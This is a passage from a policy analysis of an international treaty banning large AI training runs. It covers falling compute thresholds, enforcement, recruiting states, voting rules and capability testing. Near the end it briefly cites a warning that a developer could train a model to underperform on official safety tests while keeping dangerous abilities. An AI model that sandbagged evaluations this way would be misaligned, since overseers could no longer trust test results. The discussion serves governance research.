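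Small clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centers of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that even the original limit of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably. Enforcement at that scale depends on sales records, domestic reporting and whistleblowers, and it gets weaker with each reduction in the limit.

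Eventually the limit falls low enough to affect ordinary computers. According to MIRI, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer machines, so 16 of them equal roughly 50 to 160 home computers. Once the limit has fallen by that factor, a single home computer could reach it by running continuously for two years. If the limit falls 10x a year, this happens about two years into the treaty. At 3x a year it takes three and a half to four and a half years, and at 60x, the highest of the main estimates, about one year. The real dates would be somewhat later, because the comparison counts only arithmetic speed and home computers have much less memory.

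The monitoring threshold causes problems even sooner. If the ban threshold falls tenfold a year, it reaches 10²² FLOP after two years, where monitoring originally began. To keep the hundredfold gap between the two thresholds, members would then have to start monitoring at 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in a little over a day. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and also consider it morally undesirable.

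Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar invention during the treaty would shorten the 730 days to about 100, and the members might have little warning.

### Whether a cap slows the gains

The limit could fall more slowly if a cap on computation also slowed the search for better algorithms, which is plausible because researchers need computation to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* tested this by looking at how much computation the original experiments used for 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models.

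About half of the innovations could still have been developed under a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or under a limit of eight H100s per developer. A quarter of them needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. All the experiments behind the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could repeat in about 40 minutes. The draft treaty's thresholds would permit far more than this, and they apply to each training run rather than to a whole research project.

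Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the typical one will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might then start to slow progress. These estimates could understate a cap's effect, because they leave out failed experiments, or overstate it, because researchers under a cap would learn to use less compute. Researchers might even concentrate on methods that suit small training runs, which a coalition would want to avoid.

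This is why the draft also bans or supervises research that would make general-purpose models much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the limits enforceable. The restrictions also cover distributed training, because developers who could spread a large run over many small sites would have less need for a cluster big enough to require registration.

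### Who can change the limit

Under the draft, the technical body proposes changes to the thresholds, and the United States and China can each veto them. In an emergency, the body's Director-General can change the training thresholds or the cluster limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council at first consists of the same two countries.

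Thirty days is fast enough, because even if the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, it falls by only about 17% in a month. The vote is a bigger obstacle, since the consensus rule lets either government block a tighter limit, and a government whose companies rely on the permitted training runs would have a motive to do so. Scher and colleagues present the rule as a protection against short-term pressure because it also prevents either government from loosening the limits alone.

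The draft's regular review conferences are too infrequent to fill the gap. They take place every three years, and in that time the training compute required falls 27-fold at a rate of 3x a year, or a thousandfold at 10x.

The technical body also has to notice that a change is necessary. It can test the models that members train under supervision, but those models use only approved techniques. The first sign of a breakthrough elsewhere would have to come from intelligence work or from a model that a non-member released. If the members then lowered the cluster limit, they would have to find and register the newly covered machines. If this took 120 days, as long as the original registration, a compute requirement falling 10x a year would have halved again in the meantime.

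The European Union can already change the compute threshold in its AI Act without passing a new law. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer's duties then include evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Article 51 requires the European Commission to change the figure when technical progress makes that necessary, using a delegated act, which is a procedure for amending details of a law.

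LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The figure dated from 2023, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months, which is mainly an argument for raising it. A coalition that wants to keep a fixed capability out of reach would need a similar body to lower the threshold, which is less popular, and to act faster than the Commission has.

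Heim and Koessler recommend that officials check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs to change. They also describe thresholds that move by a rule, such as one that is always a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. That would suit a coalition that wants to supervise the frontier. To keep covering a fixed capability, the members could instead agree on a yearly reduction that takes effect unless they all vote to stop it, so any one member could keep the reduction in place. But nobody knows the right rate to within a factor of several, so the members would still have to correct the schedule as evidence came in.

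### What a lower limit costs

Even a fixed threshold covers more models every year, because developers keep increasing the size of their training runs. MIRI cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which does not assume a treaty, forecasts 165 models above that level by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Lowering the threshold would extend the ban to smaller developers. At 2025 rental prices, a training run at the draft's original ban threshold costs about $1 million, so one at 10²³ FLOP costs about $100,000 and one at 10²² FLOP about $10,000. Many startups and university groups can afford these smaller runs. If the threshold fell tenfold each year, the ban would reach them within two years.

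Inspection also becomes more intrusive. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would work on site with access to code and data. This seems workable for a few large companies but is much harder to imagine in thousands of small laboratories, some of which train on medical records or trade secrets. The draft lets the technical body adapt its checks at sensitive sites such as military data centers, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal treatment could make the treaty look unfair.

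Lowering the threshold can also block beneficial uses of AI, and MIRI says that setting it too low would give up a huge amount of value. The draft allows exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the ban threshold. As the threshold falls, more harmless projects need an exemption, and somebody has to check each one for hidden work on general-purpose models.

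Heim and Koessler describe the result as a possible dilemma for regulators. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but also a reason to raise it, because more small developers come within its scope and supervising them gets expensive. They add that a threshold does not have to fall faster than efficiency improves. If society gets better at withstanding attacks, a given capability becomes less dangerous and the threshold can fall more slowly. This helps a coalition that fears misuse more than one that fears loss of control, since better defenses against human attackers may do little against an AI system that nobody can shut down.

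### Whether training compute is a good enough proxy for risk

Some researchers doubt that training computation is a sensible basis for rules. The best-known critic, Sara Hooker, led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory when she published an essay on the subject in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds likely to fail.

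Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) sets out the case against relying on compute thresholds. Cleaner data, better fine-tuning and new designs can all make a model more capable without more training computation. Falcon 180B, for example, does worse than Llama-3 8B, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. This example is weaker than it looks, because a small model trained on far more text takes more computation than its size suggests. Risk also depends on things that FLOP counts don't capture, such as where people use a model and what safeguards it has. Developers may also focus on staying just below the threshold instead of making their models safer. Cohere develops models and so has an interest in the outcome, but most of these points are hard to dispute.

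Inference compute is a further problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold could match one trained above it if its user lets it compute for longer on each task. This has limits, since a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute without substantial further research. But lowering the training threshold does not address the problem, and a threshold that included inference would depend on how each user runs the model.

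Heim and Koessler agree that training compute is a crude proxy for risk, but they argue that critics misunderstand the purpose of a threshold. It should serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer evaluation, and regulators should then decide on safeguards from the results. They argue that the most important features of a first filter are that officials can measure it cheaply, check it from outside and know it before training begins. No other measure does as well on all three. The EU's rules largely work this way, since a developer above the threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk.

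Heim and Koessler also consider effective compute, a measure that adjusts training computation to account for improvements in algorithms. In principle, regulators would not have to keep lowering a limit on effective compute. But Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation for now, because researchers have not agreed on how to calculate it and regulators could know it only after training.

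*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds on similar grounds. Until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well, compute and cost may be the only workable proxies. If a rule only requires registration, the worst result is usually unnecessary paperwork for some companies. Restrictions on what developers may do need a more careful comparison of drawbacks and benefits.

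This defense fits the draft's monitoring requirement much better than its ban. A filter can catch harmless models because a later evaluation clears them, but a banned model is never trained, so nobody can evaluate it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but note that no one can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. That is a good argument for a ban if a single dangerous model could be catastrophic. The argument weakens as the threshold falls, because small models depend more on algorithms and know-how, and the size of a training run predicts their capabilities less well. A lower threshold would stop more harmless projects for each dangerous one, and skilled developers could still train a dangerous model below it.

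*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute at all, with an average rating of 0.28. They largely agreed (1.20) that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable, but the draft's ban comes close to using it that way.

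Survey participants moderately supported the idea of a first filter, with an average score of 0.68. But private-sector participants leaned slightly against it (−0.17), while everyone else clearly favored it (0.79). The survey did not ask about a treaty, and opinions may have changed since. Still, a coalition that plans to lower its threshold repeatedly should expect resistance from companies at every step, including many that the original limit did not affect.

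## Recruiting more states without weakening the rules

A lower threshold binds only members, so a coalition has to recruit more states to make a banned training run illegal in more places. A state with different interests may ask for looser rules as a condition of joining, so the coalition also needs a way to grow without agreeing to them.

### Whom to recruit

A state can matter to the coalition because it makes AI chips or the machines that produce them, because it already has many chips, or because a developer could move there to escape the rules.

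Very few states make anything essential to AI hardware. In a post on states outside its proposed agreement, MIRI adds memory to the bottlenecks at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

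Chip ownership is also fairly concentrated, and most of the recent supply has gone to the United States and China. MIRI considers it vital that any other country with a very large stock of chips join the coalition. It expects most of these countries to be open to persuasion because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both.

Almost any state could host a relocated project. MIRI points out that few people can advance frontier AI, so a project abroad would gain a lot if even a handful of them moved there. A member could also use a non-member's territory for research it has promised not to do. Once members suspect each other of this, they have less reason to keep their own promises.

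China matters on all three counts because it is trying to build its own chip supply chain, has the second-largest share of computing power, and is home to most of the leading open-weight developers. If the United States is already a member, recruiting China would do more to slow the release of new open-weight models than recruiting any other state.

Recruiting one state can make it harder to recruit another. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a US-led coalition with a different purpose, whose members would ban frontier training elsewhere and jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. The proposed founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries with essential parts of the chip supply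 chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list, even though TSMC is there, to make China more likely to join. A coalition that did the same would need a separate arrangement for TSMC's chips.

### How cheaper training changes the priority

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train when the coalition forms, and a developer wants to finish the run in 100 days. The developer would need the following numbers of H100 chips, if they run at 40% of their peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The costs are based on the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip.

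| Years since the start | Chips at 3x a year | Cost | Chips at 10x a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | $900 million | 29,000 | $900 million |
| 1 | 9,600 | $300 million | 2,900 | $90 million |
| 2 | 3,200 | $100 million | 290 | $9 million |
| 3 | 1,100 | $33 million | 29 | $0.9 million |

At the start, only a state with a major data center could host the project, and foreign intelligence services could probably find it. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, then after three years the project would fit in a small office almost anywhere. If it improves threefold a year, the project would still need over a thousand chips after three years, which is near the limit of what Scher and colleagues think intelligence services might detect.

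Chip makers can refuse to sell new chips to non-members but can't take back those already sold. MIRI expects the stock outside the coalition to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete. That is probably true of the number of chips, but not of what they can train. Suppose a fifth of a non-member's chips fail each year while training efficiency triples. After one year, the remaining chips could train a model that would have required 2.4 times the original stock at the start of the year.

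MIRI accepts that better algorithms could, in the extreme, cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power, but thinks this would take a state with few chips many years. That may be right for superintelligence, since nobody knows how much computation it needs, but the table suggests that three years could be enough for a capability that already exists.

It still makes sense to start by recruiting the few governments that control chip production, because their cooperation affects every chip produced afterwards. But as training gets cheaper, the coalition should direct more of its diplomatic effort to potential host states. There are well over a hundred of them, most with few chips and no strong interest in AI, and the coalition can't court each one the way it would the Netherlands.

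A coalition can reduce the number of host states it must recruit by making its rules apply to people wherever they go. Under MIRI's draft, members would make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or otherwise assist banned research in any country. MIRI also proposes paying for former AI developers to move into safer research, so outside projects would have to offer higher salaries to attract them. The threat of arrest is weaker against someone who never plans to return to a member state.

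### Incentives and penalties

The main inducement MIRI proposes is access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Poorer members would also get technical help and pay less of the cost. This matters because monitoring other states is expensive, especially while many are still outside the coalition, and small countries have little intelligence capacity. MIRI expects the United States, China and other large economies to carry most of that burden at first. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would divide the budget using a scale based on United Nations contributions.

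States that stay outside would lose access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Members would refuse to import AI services from these states, so that companies there could not undercut competitors that pay for safety and monitoring. If a state with many chips still refused to join, MIRI would add trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. A project credibly moving towards superintelligence would face sanctions first, then cyber operations, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware.

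Cheaper training weakens some of these incentives more than others. Denying chips to non-members becomes less effective because they need fewer chips for the same training run. Shared computing keeps its value somewhat better, since countries also need chips to run models for their hospitals and businesses. The effect of an import ban does not depend on the cost of training, so the coalition should probably rely more on trade over time.

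MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond when a state pursues a dangerous technology, but they are not entirely encouraging. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. A state could also join the coalition, take the technical help and then leave. To guard against this, MIRI's draft would require a departing member to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and would keep it subject to enforcement afterwards.

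Promises of access also have to be believable. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes a US export-control directive in June 2026 that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Governments may therefore want their share of the coalition's computing power on their own territory. Penalties carry risks too. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that export controls aimed at particular states or used for purely strategic ends can undermine the legitimacy of export controls in general.

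### A coalition started by middle powers

The United States and China may not agree to lead a coalition, so another proposal is for middle powers to start one without them. Middle powers here are countries with some economic weight but no realistic chance of winning an AI race. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Together, the European Union and India could roughly meet both conditions.

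Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and stop importing their AI services. If an outsider went ahead with dangerous research, members would escalate from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally full economic isolation. They would agree in advance on the response to each kind of breach, so that they could act at the same time and no single country would face all the retaliation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defense. The supporters hope that the disadvantages of staying outside would grow as the group grew, until one superpower joined and left the other isolated.

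A serious objection is that the United States could pressure members one at a time and offer each good terms for leaving. Heavy penalties for defection might help, but the plan depends mainly on governments believing the danger is extreme. Brookings notes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to matching the superpowers' spending on AI. Forethought gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice, which is to help the United States compete with China and bargain for influence in return.

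Middle powers have some leverage, because ASML, TSMC and two of the three main memory makers are in their territory. But Brookings points out that US rules already cover some chip-making equipment that companies produce abroad with American technology. The leverage comes from the supply of new chips, so it will decline as training gets cheaper. Middle powers that want to use it would do better to start early.

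### Certifying states instead of inspecting companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify whether each state's own regulator enforces them. This form of membership might suit potential host states better. The proposal is modeled on civil aviation, where an international body sets standards and national authorities apply them to airlines.

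Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell those states chips and other specialised inputs. A state with no AI industry could take part at little expense, particularly if the organization offered to monitor companies on its behalf. In a state with leading laboratories, the state's own officials would deal with the companies, which would keep foreign inspectors away from the laboratories' secrets. MIRI's agreement relies much more on international inspectors, which gives rival states stronger assurance about each other but makes joining more intrusive.

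The proposal also deals with a common weakness of sanctions, that each country would prefer the others to bear the cost of imposing them. After a transition period, a state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. If it stopped enforcing them, it would lose access to the other members' markets.

The scheme has drawbacks for this kind of coalition. Trager and colleagues' proposal covers only civilian AI, not systems that states build for their militaries or intelligence services, so it does little about a rival state's secret program. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods involved AI from an uncertified state. And a certificate is only as reliable as the regulator's ability to find violations, which declines as the banned training runs get smaller.

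### One state's decision

Suppose a small state with a few hundred AI chips is deciding whether to join the coalition. The table gives invented figures for what it would gain or lose each year by joining, when the coalition forms and after training has become much cheaper.

| Effect of joining ($ million a year) | At the start | After training gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Access to shared computing | +200 | +150 |
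| Avoiding chip denial | +250 | +50 |
| Avoiding the import ban | +150 | +150 |
| Cost of compliance | −100 | −100 |
| Income from hosting relocated developers, now given up | −50 | −400 |
| Total | +450 | −150 |

At the start, the state would join gladly. Later, chip denial hardly hurts it, and developers who no longer need a large data center would pay well to work there. Joining on the same terms then leaves the state $150 million a year worse off.

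The table leaves out safety because the state gets most of that benefit whether or not it joins, which is the free-rider problem. Barrett (1998) concludes that the difficulty of deterring free-riders, not the difficulty of making members comply, limits international cooperation.

The state should still count the extra danger it would create for itself. Suppose hosting these developers adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of a disaster that would cost the state $1 trillion and everyone else $100 trillion. The expected cost is $100 million a year to the state and $10 billion a year to everyone else. The state's loss from joining falls to $50 million, so it still stays out, even though everyone else would gain far more than that if it joined.

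The members could easily afford to pay it the missing $50 million, but other states might then threaten to host developers to get paid too. A stronger trade penalty avoids that problem. If the import ban covered enough goods to cost the state $250 million instead of $150 million, the state would join without a payment.

The economist William Nordhaus used similar reasoning in a 2015 proposal for a "climate club", whose members would cut emissions and charge a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. In Nordhaus's model, coalitions without penalties achieve little, while fairly small tariffs can hold together a large group that makes deep cuts. A uniform tariff would also mean customs officers didn't have to trace AI through supply chains. The result may not carry over directly to AI, because a country that cuts emissions only partly still helps, and the profits from hosting a leading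 AI developer could be much larger than the savings from burning coal.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) puts less weight on this kind of calculation. It compares the agreement to military alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers' alliance with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and argues that states would accept large sacrifices if they saw superintelligence as a comparable threat. In the example, a state that put the added risk at one in five thousand instead of one in ten thousand would count another $100 million against hosting and would join. But Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union when that alliance formed, whereas governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is. MIRI acknowledges that the threat may not yet be clear enough, and that coalitions last only as long as the threat does.

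### Whether a larger group can keep strict rules

In 1998, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a well-known argument for starting with few members. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates it with eleven states voting on a single policy for all members. For an AI coalition, that policy could be the compute threshold for a ban. If all eleven states join and the majority decides, the sixth-strictest state's preferred threshold wins. If only the five strictest join, the third-strictest state's preferred threshold wins. On this view, founders should begin with a committed group, agree on strict limits and admit other states once they are willing to accept those limits.

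Trager and colleagues also see advantages in starting with a small group. It may be the only way to reach an agreement soon, and because some states can go ahead by themselves, the rest may feel pressure to settle.

Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* (2002) supports the opposite approach. It shows that, under somewhat weaker assumptions about how rational states are, countries often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty than with a "narrow but deep" one. In the broad treaty, countries choose the most valuable level of cooperation that all of them will accept.

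Neither approach fits a training ban very well. A strict treaty among a few states leaves developers many other places to train, and more places become usable as training gets cheaper. But a universal treaty with a threshold high enough for every state to accept may allow the kind of model its members fear. A shallow treaty is more useful for incident reporting or shared safety tests, where even a weak common standard does some good.

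Gilligan argues that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. In Gilligan's model, states negotiate a separate limit for each member. In one example, five states pollute a shared environment. Without a treaty, the first four would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2. The first state proposes the terms.

| Emissions under the treaty | Four members | Five members |
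|---|---|---|
| First state (the proposer) | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| Second to fourth states, each | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| Fifth state | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| Total | 3.465 | 2.182 |

Adding the most reluctant state leads most of the others to cut their emissions more. The new member reduces its own emissions by only a third, but the others value that enough to accept tighter limits in exchange. Total emissions are more than a third lower than under the four-member treaty.

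In the model, the fifth state would be better off outside the four-member treaty, because it could keep polluting while the others cut back. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that no treaty takes effect unless every invited state accepts. A real coalition can't count on that, so it would need penalties like the ones in the joining example.

Partial participation also helps less with AI than with pollution. A state that cuts its pollution by a third has done a third of the job, but a state allowed to train models above everyone else's limit becomes the obvious place to build a dangerous one. According to Gilligan, the members of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals accounted for 82% of world consumption when it took effect in 1989. The United States and China have together received about the same share of AI computing power since 2022. Chemical users outside the protocol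 could cause only a limited part of the damage, but the computing power outside those two countries might be enough to train a model that endangers everyone.

The members should therefore apply the same ban to every country but vary the other duties. A country with large data centers could accept permanent monitoring and pay most of the costs. A country with few chips could promise not to host banned training, report its chip imports and admit inspectors when there is a specific concern. Countries with few chips would find this agreement much easier to sign, and it would stop banned training from moving to them, a route that becomes more important as training gets cheaper.

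Forethought's plan for an AGI project uses a similar division. A country outside the project can still be "in good standing" if it agrees not to train frontier models. In return, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Forethought would also reserve 10% of the project's equity for these countries, with half split equally and half by population. The United States would keep 52% of the votes, so these countries would share in the profits without much say in decisions.

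### How voting rules affect the limits

Research on trade agreements suggests that decision rules matter a great deal as a group grows. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) estimated how much trade between two countries increased when both belonged to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) or its 1995 successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). Both institutions increased trade most when they had the fewest members, and the effect weakened as more joined until it was no longer statistically significant. Bearce and Eldredge retained this result in the published version.

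They blame the practice of deciding by consensus, which in effect gives every member a veto. In the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. Members also failed to agree on rules against the other barriers that governments used in place of tariffs. The WTO ended the loser's power to block a ruling, but any member can still block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States did so repeatedly, and by December 2019 only one judge remained on a body that needs three to hear a case.

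This study covers one pair of institutions, and much else about world trade changed as their membership grew. Bearce and colleagues also note that the few earlier comparisons between treaties found little sign that those with more founding members were weaker. The danger seems to come less from a large founding membership than from giving each newcomer a veto over later changes. Such vetoes would be especially risky for a coalition that has to lower its threshold repeatedly.

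The two draft treaties handle voting differently. The one by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China vetoes, so new members can't loosen the limits, but they may be reluctant to join a treaty they have so little control over. The draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an executive council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that rotate among other states. A simple majority can change the training thresholds, so no single newcomer could block a tighter limit, but a majority that found the limits inconvenient could relax them.

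If the members had instead agreed on a yearly reduction that only a unanimous vote could stop, each new member would make the reduction harder to stop, because one more government would have to agree. The rule would stay in force as long as at least one member supported it. The founders would have to settle this before recruiting widely, since later members would have little reason to give up a veto they already had.

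### Recruitment in 2025 and 2026

Governments have recently formed large groups on AI quickly, but with much lighter duties than a training ban. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, is the most relevant because it includes several countries important to the chip industry. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories. Ten countries signed on 25 June alone, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on the same date.

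Sources disagree about who the founders were. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, and lists Taiwan as a guest. An adviser should check which states have signed before treating the group as a ready-made alliance of chip makers, since the Netherlands and Taiwan are the hardest to replace.

Pax Silica's members cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure. They aim to depend less on vulnerable suppliers and to attract investment, and neither goal involves limiting training. In June 2026 the United States also published a separate statement on AI, which 35 countries had signed by August. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A coalition would probably have to ask some of the same governments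 to commit to nearly the opposite.

The United States has also used trade deals to recruit states that might otherwise serve as hosts or transit points. CSIS's *The Deal of the ART* reports that US agreements with Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia include commitments to mirror American export controls. The deals exchange narrow duties for access to a large market, and a coalition could offer something similar to countries with few chips. But they also tie these countries to one superpower's policy, and China might be unwilling to join a coalition that grew out of them.

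Britain's planned Manchester Compact is closer to a coalition's purpose. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced on 30 November that Britain would seek the agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency. Britain wants countries to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. It also wants AI to serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

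The announcement contains no compute threshold and no penalty for staying out. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and its offer of expertise to other countries could be a modest incentive to take part. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both on board. But the G20 works by consensus and does not include Taiwan or most of the small states where a developer might relocate. At best, the compact could become a broad but shallow agreement on which a smaller group later builds stricter rules.

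National laws also give a coalition little to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that these jurisdictions regulate similar subjects in similar language but differ in nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold to decide which models their rules cover. For most recruits, a compute limit would be a new kind of law, and their regulators would need time and help to enforce it.

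### What new members cannot change

Even a coalition of every state would have trouble policing small groups. A government that joins promises to enforce the rules on its territory, but it still has to find the people who break them. Recruiting more states helps when a member learns of a suspicious purchase or a whistleblower comes forward, because local police can then act. But it does not make a few dozen chips in a rented office easier to notice, and trade penalties do not deter a criminal group that has no exports to lose.

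New members also can't undo past releases. People around the world already have copies of GLM-5.3 and could keep running and modifying them. But if China joined, its government could stop companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai from publishing the weights of stronger models, which would probably slow the spread of new capabilities more than any other single step.

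## Moving controls from training compute to capabilities or deployment

Lowering the threshold and recruiting more states both keep training compute as the point of control. The members could instead base their rules on what a model can do, who developed it, or who gets to use it. A dangerous skill is just as dangerous when training gets cheaper, so a rule about the skill wouldn't need a new threshold every year. But officials can't test a model they don't know about or one that doesn't exist yet.

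### What small models can already do

The case for moving controls away from training compute is stronger if models far below any plausible compute threshold can do serious harm. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, studied how much hardware an attacker would need. Puri began with test scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year (the best model scored 52%). A model's size determines which machines can run it but is only loosely related to its training cost.

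Puri then broke down real cases of disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and faked images, such as a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit, into the texts, pictures and recordings each would require. Puri measured how much computing it took to generate each item on a V100, an older Nvidia chip, using a model with under 30 billion parameters, and ran repeated simulations that varied the uncertain details, such as the length of a fake voicemail.

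A single V100 or Apple M2 Ultra could handle much of the estimated range for every campaign, and US export controls cover neither chip. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

Puri measured five ordinary, legitimate uses, including protein structure prediction, call-center transcription and object recognition for self-driving cars, and each took more computation than any of the attack campaigns. A compute limit low enough to stop the attacks would therefore also stop a great deal of normal research and business.

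Puri acknowledges an important gap in the study, which shows that the attacks are cheap to run but not that models this small would do them well enough to succeed. Puri cites some evidence that they might. In one experiment, a model with seven billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group, and in another, people identified faces generated by a small model only about 60% of the time. The results are good evidence about fraud and propaganda, but Puri did not simulate a biological attack, so they provide little evidence about the catastrophes that would lead states to form a coalition.

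### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Under a capability rule, the members first agree on a skill they consider unacceptable and a test for it. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, gives the example of clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testers then try to get the model to show the skill, preferably with its safeguards switched off, since someone who stole the model would switch them off too. If the model reaches the agreed level, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict access or stop training, depending on the rule.

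The testers could work for the developer, for a national body such as AISI, or for the coalition. Most developers' own safety policies already use capability thresholds, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A limit on risk itself would be more direct than a capability threshold. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but nobody has comparable accident records for AI.

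Members that distrust each other would probably want the coalition's own testers to take part in testing. Puri warns that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on the official tests while keeping its dangerous abilities. Even when the developer is honest, a test shows only the abilities that the testers managed to elicit.

A more basic problem is that a test requires a model that is at least partly trained, and by the time the model fails, someone may have copied or stolen it. Deleting the model would not be enough because, as Barnett points out, ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves intermediate versions. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and the developer could take a copy more easily than any outsider.

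Running the copy would be easy, because a few chips can run even a model trained on tens of thousands, and the draft treaty does not require anyone to register a cluster that small. Barnett describes two ways to control inference. Inspectors could look for forbidden workloads, such as weapons research, or they could verify that chips run only approved models. Both would require monitoring even very small clusters, so Barnett prefers to control training.

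Supporters of testing reply that compute can determine which models get tested, as in Heim and Koessler's first filter, while the test results determine what happens next. The Frontier Model Forum also considers this the best use of a compute threshold. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) points out that such a threshold lets a regulator order tests before the model is complete.

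A training-compute filter deals with part of the problem. If a planned run exceeds it, the members can require secure storage and regular tests before there is a model to steal. They can set the filter much lower than the threshold for a ban, but they still have to lower it as training gets cheaper.

Other signals could help find smaller models. The now-revoked US order of 2023 required developers to report most models above 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The coalition could also require a test whenever a developer trains on the outputs of a much stronger model. Kembery gives the example of the Phi series, which Microsoft trained partly on textbook-style questions generated by GPT-3.5, and which matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters.

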